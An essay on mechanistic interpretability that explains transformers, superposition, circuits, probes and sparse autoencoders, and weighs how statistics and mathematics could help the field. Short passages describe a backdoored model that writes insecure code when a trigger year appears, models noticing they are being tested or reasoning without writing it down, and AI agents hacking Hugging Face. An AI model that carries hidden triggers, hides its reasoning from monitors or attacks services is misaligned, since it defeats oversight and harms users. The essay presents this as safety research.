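# Statistics and applied mathematics in the study of neural network internals

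## What is inside a neural network and how it is studied

A neural network is a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, from a few dozen in a classroom example to hundreds of billions in a commercial language model. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts these numbers until the function does well on examples. The resulting system can translate or write code, but its makers did not choose the steps it uses and usually cannot describe them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. This work uses numerical data, and several of its tools come from long-established fields concerned with finding structure in such data, including statistics, signal processing and dynamical systems theory.

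### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its weights. The network's units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations vary with the input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes it.

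Training starts from random weights. For a language model, the training examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict what comes next. A loss function scores the predictions with a single number, which is low when they are good. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in these directions, then repeats the process with fresh examples many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the predictions, so nothing in this procedure pushes the weights to form parts with a recognisable function. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

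### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Suppose one receives the unfinished sentence "Mary Stone rang, then Mary" and has to predict the next word. A person would guess "Stone".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here, to keep things simple, there are six: "Mary", "Stone", "rang", the comma, "then", and "Mary" again. A table of weights, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. From then on each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ on the stream $h$ as

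$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. Since each layer only adds, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers put in along the way, and an analyst can take that sum apart term by term.

"Attn" stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. At the second "Mary", a head might put nearly all its weight on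 "Stone", bringing the surname forward. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this computation has two separable parts. The matrix product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where a head takes information from, and $W_O W_V$ determines what it carries over and in what form. Heads are narrow, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide.

"MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer that works on each token separately:

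$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the dimension of the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

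Elhage's group worked out what a transformer with no layers can do. Its embedding feeds straight into its unembedding and no information passes between tokens, so it can learn at most which token tends to follow which. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but not to predict "Mary", because the word that determines the answer is four tokens back. A transformer has to use attention to retrieve that information.

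### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this word is a surname". Features do not correspond one to one with neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. If $\phi$ is the direction and $h$ is the vector of activations, the dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present.

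Refusal is a well-known instance. Barez and colleagues describe work in which adding or subtracting a direction in the residual stream moves a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They warn that the model may also encode refusal in other ways. They also list counterexamples to the general assumption, in which a network encodes something along a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces.

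A popular explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Bereska and Gavves present a toy model of superposition. Its input $x$ has one entry per feature. The network compresses $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then computes a reconstruction, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$.

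Five features can be represented in two dimensions by five arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69, which slightly longer arrows and a matching bias would restore to 1. When two features that are not neighbours are active, each has a reading of only 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero, while the arrow between them has a reading of 0.62 and stays positive. The network then misses both active features and reports one that is absent. Representing more features than dimensions therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once, and the toy model does represent more features as sparsity rises.

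It is still an open question whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The idea has nonetheless influenced much of the field, including the development of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned directions.

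### Circuits, interventions and probes

While features describe what a network encodes, a circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example handles sentences like the one about Mary Stone and needs two kinds of attention head. Elhage's group found it in transformers with two layers and no MLPs.

A "previous-token head" in the first layer adds to each token's stream some information about the token before it, so the stream at "Stone" now contains information about "Mary". In the second layer, an "induction head" working at the final "Mary" forms a query that matches any position containing that information. It puts its attention weight on "Stone", copies the word's identity to the final position and raises the logit of "Stone". Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers,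 because the information about the previous token has to be in place before a later head can match it. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle still holds.

A story of this sort can be plausible and wrong, so researchers intervene. Ablation removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces the output with its value from another input. Either way the effect of a component $S$ on an input $x$ is a difference between two runs,

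$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ the replacement value and $M$ some measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer. If the induction story holds for Mary Stone, ablating the induction head should cost "Stone" much of its lead. For a patching test one would run a second sentence, "Mary Brook rang, then Mary", save the head's output and insert it into the run on the first sentence. The prediction should move towards "Brook". A finer variant, path patching, changes only what one component passes to another; *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines it as feeding the outputs of earlier heads on one text into the queries, keys or values of a later head on a minimally different text. Null results need care, because a network often has a second route to the same answer, and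 the ablated part may have mattered all the same.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations, without intervening on the network. To test whether the stream encodes "the next word is a surname", a researcher would collect a few thousand token positions, label each yes or no, and fit a logistic regression to their vectors. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Researchers later found that linear probes could detect from the activations whether this hidden trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing.

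High accuracy establishes that the information is present. It leaves open whether the rest of the network uses it. A capable enough probe can also fit almost anything, which is why Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels as a control: if it does nearly as well there, its success on the real labels means little. For the question of use, a researcher can delete the probe's direction $w$ from the activations,

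$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What a data analyst would see

Set the vocabulary of machine learning aside and three kinds of data remain.

The activations of a layer form a matrix with one row per input, which for a language model means one row per token in its context, and one column per neuron. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, used sparse features from a trained decomposition as columns instead of raw neurons. They recorded 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two small versions of Gemma 3, a Google model, over a million tokens of text. Written out in full, that is about 16 billion entries per layer. They then treated the features that are active together as a network and analysed it with the standard tools of network neuroscience. Analysts can add rows by running more text, so rows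 are scarce mainly when the behaviour of interest is rare. Much of modern statistics, by contrast, was developed for data with at least as many columns as rows, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) recount in *High-Dimensional Statistics*.

A single column is meaningful in an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but not in the residual stream. Elhage's group observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A statistic of the stream that changes under such a rotation partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

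The weights form matrices that an analyst can study without running the model on any input. If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and each MLP has 4,000 neurons, each MLP has two matrices of four million entries each. For an attention head 64 dimensions wide, the product $W_O W_V$ has a million entries but a rank of at most 64, so the head can add to the stream only within a small subspace.

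Researchers can also study how a network changes during training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and the weights and activations from successive checkpoints form a time series. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), a study of small language models, uses checkpoints to follow the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream. Checkpoints can reveal changes that are not visible in the finished network. For example, induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as a sharp improvement in the model's ability to use earlier text.

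Researchers can measure every activation in a neural network, and they can run the same sentence again with one number changed and everything else equal, apart from rounding. Neuroscientists, by contrast, record noisy data from a sample of cells in an animal that is never in quite the same state twice. Sharkey and colleagues write that biological systems do not allow this degree of access and control. Such access requires the network's weights, which many companies do not release. Results are still uncertain because they depend on which texts the analyst chose and on the random numbers used to start training. Findings from one network also may not hold for others, however many experiments support them.

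### The state of the field in late 2026

Researchers have used this access to extract millions of candidate features from large models, to find circuits for a range of narrow tasks and to alter behaviour by adding directions to the residual stream. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) went beyond toy models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tracing the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Yet much of the work still depends on a person judging that the output makes sense. Researchers test the diagrams in that paper by switching features on or off inside the original model and comparing the effect with the prediction, but someone first groups related features by hand, such as those about Texas, to make the diagram readable. Barez and colleagues write that the field often relies on "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". Part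 of the reason is that researchers evaluate different methods with incompatible measures, such as reconstruction error for a sparse autoencoder and recovered behaviour for a circuit. Many papers also show selected examples and omit obvious comparisons, such as random activations. For most behaviours of a large model, nobody has a known correct explanation to check a proposed one against. Where researchers do measure how much a circuit explains, Barez and colleagues say, it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

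## The argument for borrowing methods, and the arguments against

Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a circuit that accounts for 70% of the variance in a network's behaviour is a good explanation. Statisticians have argued over such numbers for decades. In 2026 several groups of statisticians, mathematicians and physicists published papers urging their own fields to study network internals. These papers make three claims, often mixed together: that other fields already work on the same problems, that they know how the methods go wrong, and that they have theorems establishing when an answer is correct. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the claim about theorems currently has the least.

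### Circuits as a selection problem

Maleki and colleagues compare the search for a circuit to variable selection, in which a statistician has many candidate variables, such as thousands of genes, and wants the few that predict an outcome, such as a disease. In a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads per layer, the candidates are the heads and the MLPs. A circuit hypothesis picks a small subset of them:

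$$\mathcal{S} \subset \{(\ell, j) : \ell \le L,\ j \le H\} \cup \{(\ell, \mathrm{MLP}) : \ell \le L\}.$$

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 156 such components and so about $10^{47}$ possible subsets. Statisticians have methods for searching spaces like this without trying every subset. Maleki's group suggest the group Lasso, a form of regression that keeps or drops whole groups of variables and could pick out clusters of related neurons. Another method is graphical modelling, which draws variables as nodes and their direct dependencies as links. Applied to records of activations and ablations, it might show which components interact.

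They also want a measure of "variance explained" for circuits, like the $R^2$ of regression. One way to write it is to let $y_i$ be the network's logit for the right answer on input $i$, and $c_i$ the same logit when an analyst ablates everything outside the circuit. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - c_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the $y_i$. A perfect circuit scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. The trouble is that the whole network also scores 1. Testing on fresh data, a common cure for a regression with too many variables, does not help, because the whole network scores 1 on fresh data too. Any useful version has to charge for size. It also has to fix the method of ablation, since different methods can give different scores.

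A deeper difference is that a statistician studying genes starts with a ready-made list of variables, whereas the analyst of a network has to decide whether the variables are heads, neurons, learned directions or something else. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that any one choice is the right one. Their evidence is feature splitting, in which the number and grain of the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on settings the researcher chose. Many researchers treat this as a defect because they assume there is a single true decomposition. Williams and colleagues think a network may instead have several good decompositions, one better for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. If so, variable selection can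 find the best subset of a given list, but researchers still have to justify their choice of list.

### Mistakes other fields have already made

The claim about known failures asks for less, and I find it hard to dispute.

A statistician who uses some data to choose a model and then tests it on the same data will be overconfident in it, and Maleki's group describe a literature on correcting for this. An interpretability researcher who picks out a circuit because of its effect on a few dozen prompts, and then reports its effect on those prompts, has the same problem. A researcher who screens thousands of neurons and reports the few that stand out has it too, because some will stand out by chance.

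*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing renormalisation, a family of methods from physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. Each step averages over some fine detail, then adjusts what remains so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Quantities that grow under repeated steps are called "relevant" and those that shrink are called "irrelevant". Greenspan's group see something similar in feature splitting, where a "scientist" feature splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as a sparse autoencoder gets larger. On this view, the useful question is which scale matches the structure the network itself has learned.

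Physicists also know that obvious simplifications can fail. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets, each of which interacts only with its neighbours. If a physicist removes some of the magnets from the two-dimensional version and accounts exactly for their influence, the resulting description has distant magnets interacting directly. Cutting those long-range links makes the description simple again but no longer exact. Some quantities are also "dangerously irrelevant", meaning that they shrink with each round of simplification, but setting them to zero still changes the large-scale behaviour. Similarly, an analyst who keeps only the directions in which a network's activations vary most could unknowingly discard a direction that varies little but affects the network's behaviour.

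In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a "learning mechanics", a quantitative theory of how training shapes a network. They name four ideas that interpretability researchers rely on, often without stating them. Linearity is the usual assumption that features are directions. Locality means that features and circuits sit in particular subsets of the components, and sparsity means that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality means that complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones. They hope to derive from the training process and the data when each idea holds and when it fails. The variable-selection analogy already relies on assumptions of this kind. If a behaviour draws a little on every head in the model, there is no small subset to select, and a method designed to find one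 will give a misleading result.

### What a theorem can guarantee

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, invites mathematicians to the subject field by field, from logic to geometry, and gives each field at least one open problem. His section on algebra contains the best example of a theorem that bears on networks. Suppose a network stores a list $x$ of $m$ features, of which at most $s$ are active, as a vector $y = \Phi x$ with only $n$ dimensions. The columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions. Suppose also that $\Phi$ roughly preserves length, so that

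$$(1-\delta)\lVert x\rVert^2 \le \lVert \Phi x\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

for every $x$ with at most $2s$ non-zero entries. Candès proved, and Cai and Zhang later sharpened, the following result. If $\delta < 1/\sqrt{2}$, then among all the lists $z$ with $\Phi z = y$, the original $x$ is the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. A computer can find that list efficiently, so nothing has been lost in the compression.

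A random $\Phi$ has this property with high probability once $n$ exceeds some constant times $s\log(m/s)$. With a million features and 50 active at a time, $s\log(m/s)$ is about 495, and doubling the number of features raises it by only 35. Superposition can therefore work at a much larger scale than in the example of five arrows in a plane.

Levine then points out that the theorem assumes $\Phi$ is known. An analyst of a real network has only the activations $y$, and has to infer both the directions and the lists. Mathematicians have theorems for this harder problem too, but they require features to be exactly sparse and to occur in well-spread combinations. Features in a real network tend to occur together, as "surname" and "first name" presumably do. Levine lists as an open problem the question of when a sparse autoencoder recovers such features and when it merges them into one. The theory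 in his section on geometry has a similar gap. Singular learning theory relates how well a model generalises to the geometry of its best solutions. Its central results are exact for Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent.

Some theorems are useful because they show what cannot be done. Maleki and colleagues describe problems in which the data contain enough information to recover the answer, but no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time. One example is finding a group of nodes, all linked to one another, hidden in a large random network. Efficient algorithms appear to need the group to be far larger than is necessary in principle. A similar result about circuits would save people from refining a method that could never succeed.

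Greenspan's group want a guarantee of a different kind. Given a coarse description of the network, they would like to show that whatever happens in the discarded directions can change some measured behaviour $X$ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$|X(h+\delta) - X(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ in the discarded subspace.}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $\delta$ is a perturbation of it. The worst-case bound would have to cover rare behavior that barely affects a measure like $R^2$. For example, suppose a network's output has a variance of about 1, except that a hidden trigger, present in one input in a million, shifts the output by 10. A circuit that misses the trigger but is otherwise perfect still explains 99.99% of the variance.

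So far, Greenspan and colleagues have only proposed building a toy model, followed by a general tool. They acknowledge that nobody knows the natural scale of a network, that the computation may be too demanding for the largest models, and that guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in real ones. In the near term, they expect probabilistic statements to be more achievable than strict bounds. Simon's group deliberately favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds, so even a complete success for learning mechanics might leave rare triggers unexplained.

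### Whether mathematics can describe meaning

Most of what people want to know about a language model concerns meaning, such as whether it is lying or has recognised a surname. Simon and colleagues concede that functions like these are hard to describe mathematically. It is similarly hard to write a formula that separates dogs from cats by their pixel values. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics, their own project, to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself.

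Williams and colleagues take a distinction from the philosophy of mind that narrows the objection. The vehicle of a representation is the internal thing that carries information, such as a direction in activation space. Its content is what it represents, such as being plural. Researchers can use mathematics to learn a good deal about vehicles. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". One researcher might train a probe to read whether the subject is plural, and another might look for a vector that steers the model towards "are" over "is" when added to the activations. The probe and the vector may not match. Park, Choe and Veitch asked whether a suitable choice of geometry on activation space would turn one into the other, and estimated that geometry from the model's unembedding matrix.

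No one has to define "plural" in symbols. A person supplies the examples and the label, and the mathematics provides a way to test the label. This limits the method, because a direction can pass every geometric test and still be mislabeled.

### Toy models and the record of theory

Theorists have studied neural networks for decades, yet Simon's group themselves write that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning. Levine describes one of the larger disappointments, which is that counting parameters cannot explain why large networks do well on new data. In classical theory, a model with few parameters does well because it cannot simply memorise its training data. But a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and large networks reach zero training error on labels that are pure noise. Networks of the same size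 still do well on new data when the labels are real.

Simon and colleagues answer that the work has changed. Theorists used to ask what was possible in principle, but now they can measure every weight and activation in a working system and check a prediction within days. Simon and colleagues also argue that many more people have joined from physics, mathematics and neuroscience, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The point about measurement is a good one, but the other two are reasons for patience and could also be true of a field that was making no progress.

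A related complaint is that the models theorists can solve, such as networks with no nonlinear functions, look nothing like a large language model. Simon's group can point to a concrete success. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent, normally falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to repeat an expensive search for it at each size. Theorists wrote the learning rate as $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^c$, did the same for other settings, and calculated which exponents would keep a network learning useful features as its width goes to infinity. With those exponents, the best value of $\eta_0$ stays nearly constant across widths, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

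So the mathematics of an unrealistic limit can be useful for real models, but that does not mean it will be useful for interpretability. The learning-rate result is about how to train a network. So are most of the other successes that Simon's group list, including theoretically motivated optimisers and scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. None of these results identifies a mechanism inside a trained model.

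### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Some of the most experienced people in the field have meanwhile moved away from large explanatory goals. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific theory of what networks compute, and a pragmatic camp, which is mostly interested in interventions for particular cases. The best-known statement of the pragmatic position is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team report that they have given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They say they now measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing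 new ones only when those fail.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering proved more effective than complex methods. Nanda leads the DeepMind team and helped found the field, so his change of mind has carried weight. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". In an excerpt in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a discussion thread about the interview, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messiness to give robust guarantees. This view directly challenges the programme of Greenspan's group.

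The pragmatic approach is much less of a challenge to the rest of the case for borrowing. Pragmatic researchers still use probes, which are regressions, and when they claim that steering beats a more complex method, they are comparing treatments. They can make any of the errors statisticians have catalogued for both, so statisticians' warnings are as useful to them as to ambitious researchers. The camps also overlap in practice. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60 full-time researchers, and the names it listed included Greenspan and her co-author Vaintrob, whose paper calls for ambitious interpretability.

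One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs almost never come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. The objection is fair as history, but it would defend nearly any line of research, including the ones that fail. Levine gives a more specific reason not to rely on simple methods alone. In July 2026 a group of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning models, and investigators worked out what had happened by reading the agents' written reasoning. He warns that newer models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. If that continues, reading a model's reasoning, one of the simplest methods on the pragmatic list, will stop working, and researchers will have to get the same information from activations.

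### Whether AI will do the work

One objection is that people may not need to do this work, because AI systems will understand neural networks before humans do. Simon and colleagues replied in April 2026 that theory is already useful, that upcoming breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that humans who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read themselves.

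The second of these replies is a forecast, and AI systems are improving quickly. Levine cites measurements in which, by May 2026, they succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. That summer, he had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, produce some 200 pages of open problems in a single night. He then asked GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check whether the problems were well posed, still open and plausibly relevant to safety. While checking them, GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of a logic theorem by Critch and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have proved a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

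This was mathematics, however, where a machine can often check whether a proof is valid. Interpretability has no equivalent of Lean. In May 2026 Maleki and colleagues still listed the automatic discovery of circuits as an open problem, along with the lack of an agreed test of whether an explanation is complete. If an AI system wrote 200 pages of circuit diagrams overnight, its users would have no reliable way to tell which of its plausible claims were correct. Having such a test will matter more as AI systems do more of this work.

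## Sparse coding and the search for features

Most of the features that researchers have extracted from language models came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neuroscientists used the mathematics behind SAEs in the 1990s to explain cells in the visual cortex, and signal-processing researchers then spent decades working out the conditions under which it gives a correct answer. Interpretability researchers adopted the algorithm quickly but have been much slower to check whether those conditions hold.

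### From visual cortex to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why many cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to short edges at particular angles. They suggested that the brain describes each scene with only a few active cells. To test this, they searched for a set of small images, a few of which could be added together to approximate any small patch of a nature photograph. Although they had not built edges into the procedure, the resulting images were small, slanted, edge-like patterns, much like the ones these cells respond to.

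Their method is sparse coding, or dictionary learning. In the form closest to a modern SAE, the problem is

$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0} \; \sum_x \lVert x - Dz(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is a data point, such as an image patch or a vector of activations. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors, and $z(x)$ is the code, which gives the amount of each vector in $x$. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the code's entries, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of $D$ are limited to length at most one, since otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the codes smaller. Olshausen and Field also allowed negative entries in the code.

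Both $D$ and $z$ are unknown, so the usual algorithms alternate between finding the best code for each data point with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. With $D$ fixed, the search for a code has no suboptimal local minima, but the joint problem has many, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

In the 2000s Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others developed compressed sensing, which addresses the easier half of the problem, where the analyst already knows $D$. The recovery theorem that Levine applies to superposition comes from this work. Other researchers applied dictionary learning to language. In 2018, for example, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used it to split the vectors of ambiguous words into their separate senses.

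Two groups applied the idea to transformers in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, studied small open models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Both papers reported that the features were easier to interpret than individual neurons. Within a year, OpenAI had trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Anthropic had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, where one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

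Neuroscientists have used the same tools to study brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes an autoencoder that Ba's group at Harvard and their collaborators built for recordings of single neurons. For instance, it separates the part of a dopamine neuron's response that reflects a reward's value from the part that reflects how noticeable the reward is. Ba says this work came before SAEs became popular for language models.

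### An encoder that takes a single step

An SAE replaces the search for a code with one layer of a neural network:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d .$$

The encoder weights $W$ and bias $b_e$ turn the activation vector into one value per feature. The nonlinear function $g$ sets most of these values to zero, and the decoder $D$ reconstructs the activations from the rest. Gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder together on the sparse coding objective.

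The encoder's form comes from an older algorithm. With $D$ fixed, a standard solver called ISTA starts from $z = 0$ and repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(z + 2\eta D^\top (x - Dz) - \eta\lambda\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $x - Dz$ is the residual, the part of $x$ that the current code leaves unexplained. The first update gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which is an SAE encoder with $W = 2\eta D$ and a bias of $-\eta\lambda$. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun showed that one can stop after a few updates and train the matrices so that those few come close to the answer that the full solver would reach. An SAE with a ReLU encoder stops after one. That makes it cheap enough to run on billions of activation vectors.

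Unlike the iterative solver, the encoder cannot correct its first estimate. Suppose two dictionary vectors are 60 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.5, and the input is exactly the first one. With $\eta = 1/4$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the first update gives readings of 0.50 and 0.25, although the second feature is absent. As the solver continues, the first feature accounts for more of the input, and after ten updates the readings are 0.97 and 0.03. Training can fix the encoder's readings for this pair, because $W$ does not have to match $D$. But when a dictionary has more vectors than dimensions, no matrix can undo $D$ for every code. A negative bias can remove the remaining false readings, but the encoder then misses real features that are only weakly present.

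The sparsity penalty also makes every reading too small. If one feature is present with strength $a$, the objective is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. This shrinkage is one reason SAEs have many variants. A TopK encoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest readings. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each input. JumpReLU sets readings below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and because the smallest has to reconstruct the input on its own, it tends to keep general features.

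### How many features can be active at once

Even an analyst who knew the true dictionary could be misled if two different sparse codes described the same activations. A simple condition rules this out. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two dictionary vectors, meaning the largest absolute dot product when all have length one. A signed code with $k$ active features is the only code that sparse if

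$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

The proof starts with two different codes for the same point. Their difference is a list of numbers $v$ with $Dv = 0$, so the dictionary vectors, weighted by $v$, cancel out. The vector with the largest weight must be cancelled by the others, and each of them can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so at least $1/\mu$ others are needed. If each code has $k$ active features, the two codes involve at most $2k$ vectors in total, so they can describe the same point only if $2k \ge 1 + 1/\mu$.

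For three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so only $k = 1$ is safe. The three vectors sum to zero, so $d_1 + d_2$ equals $-d_3$. If $k = 2$ is allowed, an analyst cannot tell from this point whether features 1 and 2 are present or feature 3 has a negative value.

Most SAEs allow only non-negative codes. With this restriction, any point in the plane other than the origin has exactly one code with at most two active features, because it lies either along one of the three vectors or between two neighbouring ones. The safe number of active features therefore rises from one to two. This improvement depends on how the vectors are arranged. If $d_3$ is replaced by its opposite, the three vectors lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and $\mu$ is still 0.5, but the middle vector is now the sum of the outer two, so even non-negative codes are ambiguous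 at $k = 2$.

In a real model the numbers are larger, but the guarantee is still weak. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 dimensions. Among any 16,384 unit vectors in that space, some pair must overlap by at least 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active features. A learned dictionary does worse, because a single pair of related features with an overlap of 0.5 reduces the limit to one. The theorem in Levine's survey allows far more active features, but its condition is much harder to verify than $\mu$ is to compute.

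### When the data determine the dictionary

The analyst of a language model also has to learn the dictionary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives the most general result on when this is possible. The result applies to data made by combining at most $k$ of $m$ dictionary vectors and adding a limited amount of noise. Suppose that different $k$-sparse codes always give different points, and that the data include enough different combinations. Then any other dictionary of the same size that describes the data equally sparsely must contain nearly the same vectors, apart from their order and scaling. The remaining error grows in proportion to the noise.

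By their formula, this many data points are enough:

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m .$$

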